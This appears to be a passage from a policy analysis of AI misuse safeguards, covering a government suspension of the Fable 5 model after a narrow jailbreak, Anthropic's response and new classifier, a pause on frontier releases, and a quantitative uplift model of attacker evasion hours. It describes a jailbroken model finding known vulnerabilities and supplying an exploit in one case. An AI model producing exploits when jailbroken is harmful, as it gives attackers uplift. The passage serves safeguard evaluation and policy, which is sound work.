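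Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak behind the directive did not contradict the company's claims. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had said it doubted that perfect resistance was currently possible. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model also provided an exploit in one case.

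One narrow jailbreak is consistent with the claim that no one had found a universal one. But the government did not have to accept the lack of a known universal jailbreak as the right standard, and there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak had to be to matter. Anthropic later proposed its severity scale partly so that companies and governments could discuss such cases in the same terms.

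The government lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. The repair took less than the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but nobody had access in the meantime. Shutting off access limited the risk, but few companies would choose to do it for every jailbreak.

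### Holding back a model

By November 2026, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay about slowing AI development. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

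Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Johnson's article mistakenly applies the six weeks to the pause on releases, which is a separate decision and the only one of the two that depends on the misuse classifiers.

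The uplift model helps explain why a more capable AI model needs better safeguards. Suppose a new model cuts the invented project from 140 hours to 80. With the same 100 hours of evasion, the total is 180 hours, and expected successes double from 1.6 to 3.2 a year. The developer would have to raise the evasion time to 160 hours to return to the earlier risk. If the new model also made each completed project more likely to succeed, 160 hours would be too few.

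Amodei's explanation, as Johnson quotes it, doesn't specify how the classifiers fell short or how many hours of attack they would have to withstand. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the standard is strict, or whether Anthropic has met it when releases resume. Johnson also reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could check the red-team results behind such a decision, but the public would benefit only if they were free to publish their findings.
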